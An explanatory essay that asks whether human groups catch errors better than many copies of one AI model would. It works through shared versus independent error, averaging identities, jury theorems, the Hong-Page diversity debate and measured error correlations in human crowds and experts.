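# Do human groups have the error-correcting diversity that copies of one AI would lack?

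## The claim that human groups correct errors that identical AIs would share

A group corrects an error when one member notices a mistake that another has made. Writers on artificial intelligence often claim that human groups have this ability and that groups of identical AI systems would mostly lack it. A company can run one AI model as thousands of simultaneous copies, and a blind spot in the model is then a blind spot in every copy. People come to a question with different upbringings, training and temperaments, so somebody in the room will usually (the claim goes) see what the others missed. The argument has three steps:

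1. Copies of an AI model share their internal settings, and therefore share the mistakes that those settings produce.
2. Human institutions contain people who err differently from one another.
3. Human institutions therefore catch mistakes that a group of copies would let through.

*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on AI risk from Australia's Gradient Institute, notes that people send three engineers to check a bridge and seat two pilots in a cockpit because one person may catch what another missed. Organizations rely on the same intuition when they assign several AI agents to one task. But if the agents all run on the same model, or on models with similar data and training, they may agree only because they are all wrong in the same way, and from outside this looks exactly like successful checking.

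The explainer supports its claim about machines with a study of more than 350 language models, but supports its claim about people only with the sentence "In a genuinely diverse group, one member's weakness is another's strength." That sentence is nearly true by definition. Whether a jury, a hospital board or a scientific field is diverse in this sense is an empirical question, and the whole argument is weak on this point.

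### What copies share, and how they can still differ

The AI systems in question are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) explains that such a model, at its core, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text before it. The model's weights are the numbers it uses to make this prediction, and a large model has many billions of them. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on an enormous body of text and then, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and give the kind of answer they prefer. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed. A copy collective is a set of many running instances of one model with the same weights.

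Copies can still give different answers, partly because their contexts may differ. The context is all the text a model can use when it predicts the next token: the prompt (the question or instruction from a user or another program), any documents, the earlier conversation and whatever the model has written so far. A copy with an accident report in its context can answer questions about the accident that a copy without it can only guess at.

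Two copies with identical contexts can still produce different outputs because of random sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The drawn token joins the context and affects everything after it, so a different third word can lead to a different chain of reasoning and conclusion.

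Suppose the weights give a wrong answer to a factual question 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. Of 1,000 copies, about 700 will be wrong, and a majority vote will almost certainly return the wrong answer. If the percentages are reversed, the vote will almost certainly be right, even though about 300 copies are wrong. Voting among copies therefore removes errors that come from random sampling, but it doesn't correct the weights' tendency to favor a wrong answer.

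A different prompt can change the lean, but how much has to be measured. *How I tried to build a crowd of AIs* (2026), a blogger's hobby experiment with quiz questions, suggests that changing a model's mistakes is harder than it looks. The first six ways of varying the setup from outside left the mistakes much the same, and only asking the questions in different languages produced different ones. The experiment should carry little weight, but it illustrates how copies can write different things and still make the same mistakes.

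### Shared error and independent error

Five people weigh the same 1,000-gram parcel on a kitchen scale that reads 200 grams too high. Four of them also misread the dial slightly, so the five recorded weights are 1,190, 1,195, 1,200, 1,205 and 1,210 grams. The average is 1,200 grams, because averaging cancels out the misreadings but leaves the scale's 200-gram error.

The misreadings are independent error, the part of a mistake that is specific to one judgement and tends to cancel in an average. The 200 grams are shared error, the part that all members of a group make in the same direction on the same question. Averaging cannot remove shared error, however many people take part. Comparing the scale with a neighbor's would reveal the fault, unless both were the same make.

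The closest human equivalent to a copy is the same person trying again. *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports data from people who guessed a distance twice. With absurd guesses removed, the error was 858 km on the first guess and 898 km on the second. Averaging each person's two guesses reduced it only slightly, to 845 km, while averaging guesses from two different people did much better. This gives some support to the claim about human groups, because another person brings some different errors, which a second try by the same person mostly does not.

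How well people can correct each other's errors depends on how much they differ in ways that lead them to make different errors on the same question. These differences are error-correcting diversity. Two colleagues can disagree about music, vote for different parties and write in different styles, and still believe the same false thing about a drug's side effects. Such differences don't make a group better at finding its mistakes.

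### Copying as an advantage

The early literature on copied minds was mostly about loyalty and productivity, with little on blind spots. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, software models of particular human brains that are close enough to do the same work. An owner could save an emulation at peak productivity, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. The owner could test the saved version to establish its motives, and regular deletion would stop the copies from drifting away from them. Shulman called a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims a superorganism, and expected such groups to outcompete emulations that cared about their own survival.

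Shulman's paper does not discuss errors of judgement that all the copies share. Yet the deletion that keeps motives stable would also erase anything only one copy had learned. Shulman relies on differences between members in one proposal, which is to police a treaty between two superorganisms with joint inspection teams. Each team would include copies from both sides, and every member could raise the alarm independently. This check depends on distrust between lineages, so copies of a single lineage could not provide it.

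In a blog reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that a workforce of brief copies of one central mind would lose much of its ability to innovate. He argued that copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge again, and that the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expected a copied emulation to start with the original's memories and mental habits, then diverge as their experiences differed. He predicted work teams whose members are alike in age and other social categories but have "a diversity of information sources and thinking styles". In another blog post, *Cooperate Or Specialize*, he added that firms would avoid depending on any one clan of copies, because clans would favor their own members and be poorly suited to many jobs.

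Hanson's reasons are mostly favoritism and bad matches of skill to task, which are related to the worry about blind spots but distinct from it. *Are Two Of Robin Hanson's Heads Better* (Pragmatarian, 2017) preserves a Twitter exchange from that year in which Pragmatarian raised that worry by comparing Hanson's future to a jury of 12 copies of the same wise person. Hanson replied that his book was about what would happen and mostly not about what would be desirable, which doesn't answer the objection.

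Hanson's emulations also differ from today's models in that they learn on the job, so two copies naturally grow apart. Copies of a language model with fixed weights can diverge only through their contexts, and a fresh context erases the divergence.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, in the wording of the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Human collectives waste effort because their members never quite want the same thing. A "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid that. Bostrom also warned that high collective intelligence does not guarantee wisdom. He imagined an organization of superbly coordinated knowledge workers that could run almost any business and invent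 almost any technology, but still got a few big questions entirely wrong, such as whether to take precautions against its own extinction. These workers need not be copies, and the example leaves open whether more varied workers would have judged better.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagined Google replacing all 30,000 of its middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with "everything flowing from a single coherent vision". No employee would pursue aims at odds with the firm's. Patel gave a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way. He did not discuss what happens if the vision contains a mistake that every manager shares, but he argued that profits and losses have to keep a firm's internal planning tied to reality, and that a firm that grows too large may drift away from it. In this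 picture, the market corrects the firm's errors, and the people or copies inside the firm need not differ.

### What people share

Recent papers on the sameness of AI output tend to assert human diversity without qualification. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares AI models with human legal judgments, calls human judgment "intrinsically heterogeneous" and attributes this to life histories, values and cultural backgrounds. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025), a paper on language models and linguistic diversity, makes a more careful claim. It concedes that people are biased and that society partly shapes their biases, but says that each person develops a slightly different set over time and that some people question their own. But slight differences do not correct a large bias that everyone shares, as in the example of the misread dial.

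People share the same kind of brain, with the same limits of memory and attention. Members of a society absorb many of the same assumptions, and members of a profession learn from the same books. Bostrom speculates that philosophy has moved so slowly because the human cortex is unsuited to it, which would be a shared error that no human group could correct by voting. He also recalls that slavery had the full support of law and moral custom in the American South a century and a half ago, and he sees glaring deficiencies in the moral beliefs of every earlier age. But the example of slavery also shows that people can correct a shared error, though this one took generations and a war.

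*Bovine 27*, a satirical forum post from 2026, makes the point about schooling most sharply. In it, Socrates, Plato and Aristotle fear a coming surplus of cattle and count four independent lines of evidence for it. Socrates then notices that the Pythagoreans trained the geometers, the geometers informed his own observations, and the other sources are linked in similar ways. The post concludes that a thousand experts who learned from the same masters might as well be one expert. This is strictly true only if the experts all make the same errors, which doesn't happen in any real profession. The post was written with help from an AI model and gives only 60–75% confidence for most of its claims. Its argument is sound, though. If common origins make AI copies unreliable as checks on each other, they should also make people less reliable as checks, to the degree that people share them.

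*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), mainly a study of AI teams, also examined people who labelled images, judged emotions in video clips and forecast world events, and reported that "Human errors show the same structure". Its forecasting data cover 6,608 forecasters from a research project called the Good Judgment Project. Forecasters who had received the same randomly assigned training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. Members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as members of different teams. Team membership may not have been random, so the team result is only an association.

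This seems to count against the worry about schooling and in favor of one about people copying each other, but a training module for forecasters involves much less training than a medical degree. The analysis also measured only shared errors beyond what the difficulty of each question would predict. If a bias rooted in shared human biology made all the forecasters miss a question, the method would classify the question as hard and fail to detect the shared error.

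Models also learn from human writing, so they can share human biases. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that three nominally independent AI systems failed in the same ways when forecasting, and that these failures amplified biases people already hold. Where a model amplifies a human bias, a human reviewer is inclined to make the same mistake, and is therefore a weaker safeguard than the three-step argument requires.

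These points don't require people to be as alike as copies of one AI. They make the difference one of degree, not of kind, so it matters how large the difference is and which human group is compared with which group of machines.

### The groups to compare

"Human group" can mean at least three things. Strangers who answer a question separately are the closest that people come to independent judges, though even they share a species and often a culture. Experts from one school of thought know far more, but they have had the same teachers and use the same methods, so their remaining mistakes may overlap. Institutions with rules and rivals, such as courts, scientific journals and markets, add a way of correcting errors that does not depend on people thinking differently. A defense lawyer's job is to look for weaknesses in the prosecution's case, and the lawyer would do so even if the prosecutor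 had an identical mind.

The machine groups are either copies of one model or mixtures of models from several developers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting developers may overstate how varied a mixture is. On one leaderboard (a public ranking of models by test results), *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong.

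Any real group of people or machines will seem to agree too much when compared with an ideal of perfect independence. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed that the result depends on which baseline for independence the researcher picks and which models and questions are tested. Two models that both pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones will agree more often than their accuracies alone predict, even if neither influences the other. The same is true of two people. A fair comparison therefore needs people to answer the same questions as the models, with agreement measured by the same statistic for both groups.

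Differences in organization can mislead in the same way. Comparing a court with a thousand copies of one AI that all have the same prompt tests the court's procedure as well as its people. Copies can use that procedure too, since one can be told to prosecute and another to defend. Only the part of the court's performance that comes from differences between its members is therefore evidence for error-correcting diversity.

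## How shared errors limit what a group can gain by averaging

When several people estimate a quantity and take the average as their joint answer, an exact identity links the group's error to the errors of its members. Call the true value t, one member's estimate x, and the average of all the estimates m. A member's error, x − t, is the sum of the member's distance from the group average, x − m, and the error of the average itself, m − t. Squaring gives:

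(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average this over all the members. The middle term drops out, because distances from an average always add up to zero, and rearranging the rest gives:

(m − t)² = average of (x − t)² − average of (x − m)²

The last term is the variance of the estimates, which measures how widely they spread. So the group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) use this identity to explain which AI models' forecasts are worth combining. They credit the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby's 1994 paper on neural networks.

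A variance is never negative, so a group's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. This holds for any group, including a group of copies. But the group may still do worse than its best member, and it may be far from the true value. The table shows some cases where the true value is 100.

| Estimates | Group average | Members' average squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
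|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 90, 130 | 100 | 467 | 467 | 0 |
| 120, 130, 140 | 130 | 967 | 67 | 900 |
| 120, 130, 140, 130 | 130 | 950 | 50 | 900 |
| 120, 130, 140, 70 | 115 | 950 | 725 | 225 |

In the first group, the errors cancel exactly. Everyone in the second group guesses too high, so averaging leaves a shared error of 30, and the person who said 120 is closer than the group's average.

The bottom two rows each add a fourth member to this second group. Both newcomers are off by 30, but the one who says 130 repeats the group's mistake and leaves its error at 30, while the one who says 70 cuts it to 15. The second case is a simple example of error-correcting diversity, because the newcomer's error partly offsets the group's. Spread alone doesn't guarantee this benefit. A newcomer who said 170 would raise the variance from 67 to 350 and increase the group's error to 40.

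The identity is also called the Diversity Prediction Theorem. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects to its use as an argument for diversity because ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in it. If every member is exactly right, the group is right without any diversity, but a group with very diverse estimates can still be far off.

### The effective number of judges

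The identity applies to a single question after the estimates have been collected. Predicting how much a larger group would help requires r, the correlation between its members' errors.

Take N equally accurate judges whose errors average out to zero over many questions, with variance v, and suppose that every pair of judges has the same error correlation. The expected squared error of their average is the sum of N variances, each equal to v, and N(N − 1) terms for the pairs, each equal to rv, all divided by N². This simplifies to v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. A group of n fully independent judges would have an expected squared error of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

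n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

As N grows, n approaches a ceiling of 1/r.

| Error correlation r | Effective number, 10 judges | Effective number, 100 judges | Ceiling, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a modest correlation between judges' errors greatly limits what a group gains by averaging. At r = 0.3, ten judges are worth 2.7 independent ones, and adding ninety more raises that only to about 3.3. The root-mean-square error of the hundred judges' average is still 55% of a single judge's, compared with 10% if their errors were independent and 95% if r were 0.9.

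In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) credit the formula to Kish (1965) and find a correlation of about 0.9 between copies of the small models they tested. They also cite Clemen and Winkler's 1986 work on forecasting from dependent sources, in which positively correlated forecasts carry less information than their number suggests.

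Correlations in a real group vary from pair to pair. If the judges are equally accurate, the formula still works with the average correlation over all pairs. If a hundred judges belong to two schools of fifty, with a correlation of 0.9 within each school and none between the schools, they are worth 2.2 independent judges. One judge from each school would already be worth 2. Adding a third school whose errors are independent of those in the first two would help far more than adding a thousand members to the existing schools.

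### A bias on one question, a correlation across many

Shared error appears as a bias on a single question, where the judges' answers cluster around the wrong value. Across many questions, it appears as a correlation between the judges' errors, because when one judge guesses too high, the others tend to as well.

Suppose a shared error pushes every judge's guess 30 too high on one half of a long list of questions and 30 too low on the other. Each judge also makes a private error, typically about 10, that is unrelated to anyone else's. The shared error has a variance of 900 and the private error a variance of 100, so the correlation between two judges' errors across the list is 900/(900 + 100), or 0.9. One judge has an expected squared error of 1,000. Averaging the guesses of a hundred judges reduces this only to 900 + 100/100, or 901, even though their private errors on any one question are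 unrelated.

Taking the median doesn't remove a shared error either. As Fortuna and Bertalanič point out, if everyone's answer goes up by 30, so do the mean, the median and the trimmed mean (which leaves out the extreme answers). Removing the shared error requires information from outside the answers, such as known solutions to similar questions.

The correlation between group members' errors doesn't capture all the error they share. It measures how their errors vary together around their averages, so it misses a bias that is the same on every question. If everyone used a kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too high, that bias would not affect the correlation. Researchers therefore have to measure the average error separately and include its square in the total squared error.

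Noise can make a group look more diverse without making its average more accurate. If the judges in the example become careless, and the variance of their private errors rises from 100 to 900, the error correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the effective number of a hundred judges rises from 1.1 to almost 2. But the squared error of their average rises slightly, from 901 to 909, because each judge has become worse and their shared error hasn't changed. For this reason Fortuna and Bertalanič refuse to treat a low correlation by itself as evidence of diversity. The same caution applies when comparing people with AI models. If people are merely noisier, their errors will correlate less, even if they share exactly the same biases.

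### Why large majorities can be wrong

Many institutions vote instead of averaging, and the classic argument for the reliability of majority voting is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right when the number of voters is a larger odd number, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with 3 voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101.

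Now suppose the questions differ. On four questions in five, each voter is right 70% of the time, but the fifth is a trick question, on which each voter is right only 20% of the time. The voters never speak to each other, and their votes on any given question are independent. Average competence is still 60%, since 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. But the majority in a large group will almost always get the four ordinary questions right and the trick question wrong, so it is right on about 80% of questions, and adding more voters cannot raise its accuracy above that.

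With three voters, the majority is right 64.8% of the time despite the trick questions, the same as in Condorcet's case. A gap appears only as the group grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right 80% of the time with the trick questions, compared with 98% in Condorcet's case. A correlation of only about 0.17 between any two voters' correctness, measured over all the questions, produces this gap.

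A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but it doesn't make their votes independent, because common causes can still push them in the same direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence (such as a witness the whole jury heard), shared concepts and methods, and even heat or noise in the room. If the witness is a convincing liar, most jurors will make the same mistake.

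One could try to rescue the theorem by treating votes as independent once their common causes are held fixed. But the competence premise then requires voters to be right more often than not under every set of common causes, including the lying witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension, because the more circumstances one holds fixed to secure independence, the less plausible it is that voters are competent in all of them. For this reason, *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) calls Condorcet's theorem inapplicable in its current form.

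The two philosophers also proved a replacement. They require only that a voter's chance of being right be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. Majorities in larger groups are then still more reliable than those in smaller groups, but their reliability usually levels off below certainty. As the group grows, the share of questions the majority gets right approaches the share on which circumstances favor the truth, plus half the share on which they favor neither side. The trick-question example doesn't meet their condition, because voters are 30 points below a coin toss on some questions and never 30 points above it. But its 80% limit follows from the same reasoning.

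In 1992, Ladha modelled the dependence between voters directly, using a correlation for each pair, and in 1995 proved results in which majority decisions improve as votes become more independent. Greater independence makes it more likely that some voters are right when others are wrong.

### Whether difference can make up for ability

Finding members with different errors may mean accepting less able ones. A weaker member lowers the group's average competence but adds a vote that may offset another member's mistake, and either effect can be larger. Hong and Page (2004) famously concluded in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen team beats a team of the best individuals. Political theorists have used the result to defend democracy against rule by experts, and Page has recommended it to employers.

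Hong and Page's mechanism is search, not averaging. Page explains in *Making the Difference* that the gain comes from combining tools, since two tools together can solve a problem that neither can solve alone.

Hong and Page's simulation has 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Simple algorithms called agents search for high values. Each agent has three step lengths between 1 and 12. An agent with steps of 1, 4 and 11 checks the point one place ahead, then four, then eleven. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of its steps leads to one. In a group, each agent starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no member can improve on the result.

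Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best agents reached an average value of 92.6, and groups of ten random agents reached 94.5. The best agents tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. The random agents were more varied and only slightly less able. In one typical run, the best of all the agents scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the result, with these main assumptions:

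- An agent never makes a solution worse, and running it again from the point where it stopped changes nothing.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- At every point short of the best solution, at least one agent can find an improvement.
- One agent performs better on average than any other.

They then draw agents at random from this population, with repeats allowed. The theorem states that, with probability one, there are two numbers, N and a smaller N₁, such that a group of N₁ agents drawn at random does better than a group of the best N₁ agents from a separate random draw of N.

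In a small example from Romaniega, four solutions, a, b, c and d, are worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. The best agent can improve a to b and c to d, but it can't improve b. A second agent can improve only b to c. Starting from a, the best agent reaches b, the second agent moves on to c, and the best agent finishes at d. A hundred copies of the best agent would stop at b, because none of them can improve it.

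Copies therefore lose in this theorem because of how Hong and Page define an agent. They acknowledge that the "best" group consists of identical agents only because they used a finite version of the model, and say that in a more general version the group's members would be similar but not necessarily the same. So the theorem gives no independent evidence that copies of an AI model would fail. Random sampling may lead a second copy of a language model to try something the first did not, and copies can divide a task. The theorem doesn't address whether that would get them past a shared blind spot.

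### Thompson's objection and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because Hong and Page overlooked ties. If two solutions have the same value, an agent can move from one to the other without improving, and a group can then fail to reach the best solution. Ruling out ties repairs the proof.

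Thompson used a die to show why the repaired theorem is trivial. Each face stands for one of six agents, with the best agent on face 1. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six, and by assumption the six together always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws will produce well over fifty copies of agent 1, so the "best fifty" are all copies of agent 1, which by assumption do no better than one. The random group does better because it contains the best agent and all the others. Applying the theorem to hiring would require identical copies of the job applicants.

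Thompson also criticized the simulation, which doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Hong and Page had scored two agents as diverse when their step lengths differed in each position. Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity score, and they did worse than the median random group. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which is known to help algorithms, and had nothing to do with diversity.

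Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reply convincingly to this last point in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Under Hong and Page's score, an agent with steps of 1, 2 and 3 and an agent with steps of 3, 1 and 2 count as completely different, although they use the same three steps. Grim and colleagues built groups, without any randomness, to cover as many different step lengths as possible, and those groups beat the random ones. They also reproduced the original finding, with random groups ahead in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. On the theorem, they cite Page for a repair of the problem with ties, and Kuehn for the view that Thompson's other criticisms do not much affect how political theorists use the result.

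Romaniega disagrees with that view. He restates the theorem without clones or probability. If the best agent sometimes gets stuck and somebody else can always help, the whole group does better than the best agent alone. Hong and Page's assumptions also imply that a large enough random group always reaches the best solution unanimously, which is implausible for a real group such as a parliament. Romaniega proves the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity, under assumptions he considers more realistic.

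The simulation is more informative than the theorem, but its result depends on the kind of problem. Hong and Page assign values at random, so an agent that excels on one problem has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues therefore suggest calling the "best" agents the luckiest. They smoothed the landscape so that neighboring points had similar values, which allows gradual progress and lets skill carry over from one problem to another. Beyond a fairly low degree of smoothness, groups of the best agents did slightly better than random groups. The random groups did better again when agents could draw on a much larger range of step lengths.

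According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (2023), random groups are more varied than groups of experts under similar conditions, when the problem is rugged and there are many methods to draw on. However, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022) concludes from a replication that Hong and Page's models provide no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

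The agents in all these simulations are algorithms, so the results need a test on people. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) describes such a test by Krause and colleagues, in which diversity beat ability when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when they worked on an abstract statistical problem. This may be because guesses about marbles fall on both sides of the truth, while most people err in the same direction on an abstract problem.

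## How closely people's errors agree before they talk to each other

In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, the Dutch chain Holland Casino invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a container shaped like a champagne glass. The closest guess won €100,000. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analyzed almost 1.2 million guesses. Players could talk to each other, so the guesses are not strictly independent, but they show how much error a very large crowd can share.

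Among people who guessed more than once, a typical first guess was off by a factor of about six. Some guesses were so large that the plain average was more than four times the true number every year. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so gives huge numbers less weight. It was 19% too low in 2013, 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015. It was closer to the true number than 90% of individual guesses in 2013 but only about half in 2015, even though more than 160,000 people took part that year.

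On the logarithmic scale, the crowd's squared error was about 1%, 5% and 11% of that of a typical first guess in the three years. Over all three contests, the error correlation was roughly 0.06, which is close to independence. But the correlation is low mainly because individual guesses were so bad. The 86% overshoot was small compared with individual errors of several hundred percent, but adding more players would not have removed it.

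Football betting shows people erring in the same direction much more consistently. Gamblers on the American National Football League (NFL) often bet against a point spread, the winning margin that the favorite (the stronger team) has to exceed for a bet on it to pay. In an example from Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, the New England Patriots had to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers by more than 6.5 points. Bookmakers try to set the spread so that each side of the bet wins half the time.

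Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, ran a season-long experiment in which fans bet more than $20,000. The spreads put favorites at a disadvantage, so betting on underdogs was the better policy. The fans still bet on favorites more often, even when they knew about the disadvantage, and their bias grew over the season. Simmons argues on Data Colada that people first ask themselves who will win the game, which is usually the favorite, and rarely talk themselves out of that impression.

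When the fans instead estimated how many points each team would win or lose by, their predictions were unbiased and more accurate. The shared error depended on the form of the question, so a group whose members make the same error on one version may do well on another. Expertise did not help much. Simmons later entered a prediction contest at the Wharton School, a business school, where every one of his colleagues picked significantly more favorites than underdogs. Larger crowds also did not help in the betting market studied in Shank's *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, where the share of bets on the favorite rose as more people placed bets.

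### Experts who work from the same information

Experts often agree closely without talking, because they look at the same facts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell in a year. All of them had the same five pieces of information, and the average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

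Broomell and Budescu explain such figures with a simple model. An expert gives each of several cues, such as test results or past sales, a weight and adds them up, with some random error. Two experts agree more if they use similar weights and less if their random errors are large. In most realistic cases, though, agreement depends most on how closely the cues correlate with each other. If every cue points the same way, experts who rely on different cues will still reach nearly the same answer.

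To test the model, Broomell and Budescu asked 16 fantasy baseball enthusiasts to value players from four or five statistics, without seeing the players' names. The correlation between judges was 0.61 in the group whose statistics correlated least (0.27 on average) and 0.88 in the group whose statistics correlated most (0.74). Each participant also judged 20 players twice, a few days apart. The typical noise in these repeated judgements implies a correlation of about 0.8 between a person's first and second answers. Two enthusiasts given the same few statistics could therefore agree with each other about as closely as one enthusiast agreed with his own earlier answers.

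This is slight evidence, because each group had only three to five people, but it suggests that much of the independence between human judges comes from their having different information. People who take advice tend to overlook this. Budescu and Yu (2007), in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, found that decision-makers were more confident when their advisers agreed, but their confidence did not depend on how strongly the advisers' cues were correlated.

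However, these correlations are hard to use because at least some of them are between judgements, not errors. Two perfect judges would give identical answers and make no errors. Or suppose the true values in a set of questions have a variance of 150, and each judge adds an independent error with a variance of 100. The judgements then have a correlation of 150/250, or 0.6, although the errors are unrelated. Putting 0.6 into the formula for the effective number of judges gives a ceiling of 1.7, but the average of a very large group would be almost exactly right.

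Accuracy doesn't explain all of the agreement in the baseball experiment. The average correlation between a judge's valuations and the players' real value was 0.66. If the judges' valuations had only the true values in common, they would have correlated with each other at 0.66², or about 0.44. The observed correlations were higher in every group. Assuming all four groups were equally accurate, removing the part due to the true values leaves correlations between judges' errors of very roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

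### The claim that human errors correlate at 0.1 to 0.3

In a paper comparing AI forecasters with people, Spiro states that the error correlation between members of a human crowd is typically 0.1 to 0.3, while the three AI models in the same paper averaged 0.77. Spiro credits the human range to a 2014 paper on select crowds by the psychologists Mannes, Soll and Larrick, but doesn't say which task or table it comes from.

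A select crowd is a handful of judges chosen for their past accuracy. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an earlier manuscript by Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), tests this method on 40 laboratory data sets, in which nearly 1,400 people privately estimated things like temperatures, distances, prices and weights, and on about 28,000 forecasts of American economic indicators by professional economists. Averaging everyone's estimates gave an error 37% smaller than the average participant's in the laboratory data and 21% smaller than the average economist's in the forecasts.

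The size of these gains gives a rough check on Spiro's figure. The laboratory data sets had about 35 people each. Averaging 35 people's estimates would reduce the typical error by about 65% if the correlation between their errors were 0.1, and by about 43% if it were 0.3. The actual reduction was 37%, which implies a correlation of about 0.4. The same calculation for the economists gives about 0.6. Both results are approximate, because the calculation assumes that absolute errors shrink in the same proportion as root-mean-square errors and counts any bias as shared error. But both are above the range Spiro cites, which is probably too low for these tasks.

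Spiro also calculated the models' errors in a way that pushes the correlation up. Each error was the forecast probability minus 1 if the event happened, or minus 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who knew nothing and chose unrelated probabilities, averaging 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, would both usually be too low when an event happened and too high when it didn't. If half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, although they shared no bias or method. Human forecasters scored in this way could have high correlations too, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.1 to 0.3 is weak evidence that the models are more alike than people.

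The table converts the human figures into effective numbers of judges. "Errors, estimated" marks the correlations calculated above from other published results. The methods differ too much between rows to support a ranking of the tasks.

| Task | Source | What the correlation describes | Correlation | Effective number, 10 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a container | van Dolder and van den Assem | Errors, estimated | 0.06 | 6.5 | 17 |
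| No task named | Spiro | Errors | 0.1–0.3 | 2.7–5.3 | 3.3–10 |
| Temperatures, prices, distances, weights | Mannes and colleagues | Errors, estimated | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Economic indicators | Mannes and colleagues | Errors, estimated | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Value of baseball players | Broomell and Budescu | Errors, estimated | 0.3–0.8 | 1.2–2.7 | 1.3–3.3 |
| Value of baseball players | Broomell and Budescu | Judgements | 0.61–0.88 | 1.1–1.5 | 1.1–1.6 |
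| Advertising pages | Broomell and Budescu | Judgements | 0.60 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Medicine | Broomell and Budescu | Not stated | 0.76–0.79 | 1.2–1.3 | 1.3 |
| Economic modelling | Broomell and Budescu | Not stated | 0.82–0.96 | 1.0–1.2 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Sports forecasting | Broomell and Budescu | Not stated | 0.84–0.97 | 1.0–1.2 | 1.0–1.2 |

The casino contest, where people were guessing wildly, is the only task in the table on which ten people come close to being ten independent judges. On the other tasks, excluding the row with no named task, ten people are worth between one and three independent judges.

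This overlap helps explain why a few good judges can do as well as a large panel. Among the economists, crowds of the two to ten with the most accurate recent forecasts had errors 26% smaller than the average economist's. The full panel's errors were 21% smaller, and relying on the single most accurate recent forecaster reduced errors by only 15%. Mannes and colleagues mention Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate economist in a panel of about 50 in late 2005, who ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation for the next half-year.

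### How large the crowd's advantage is

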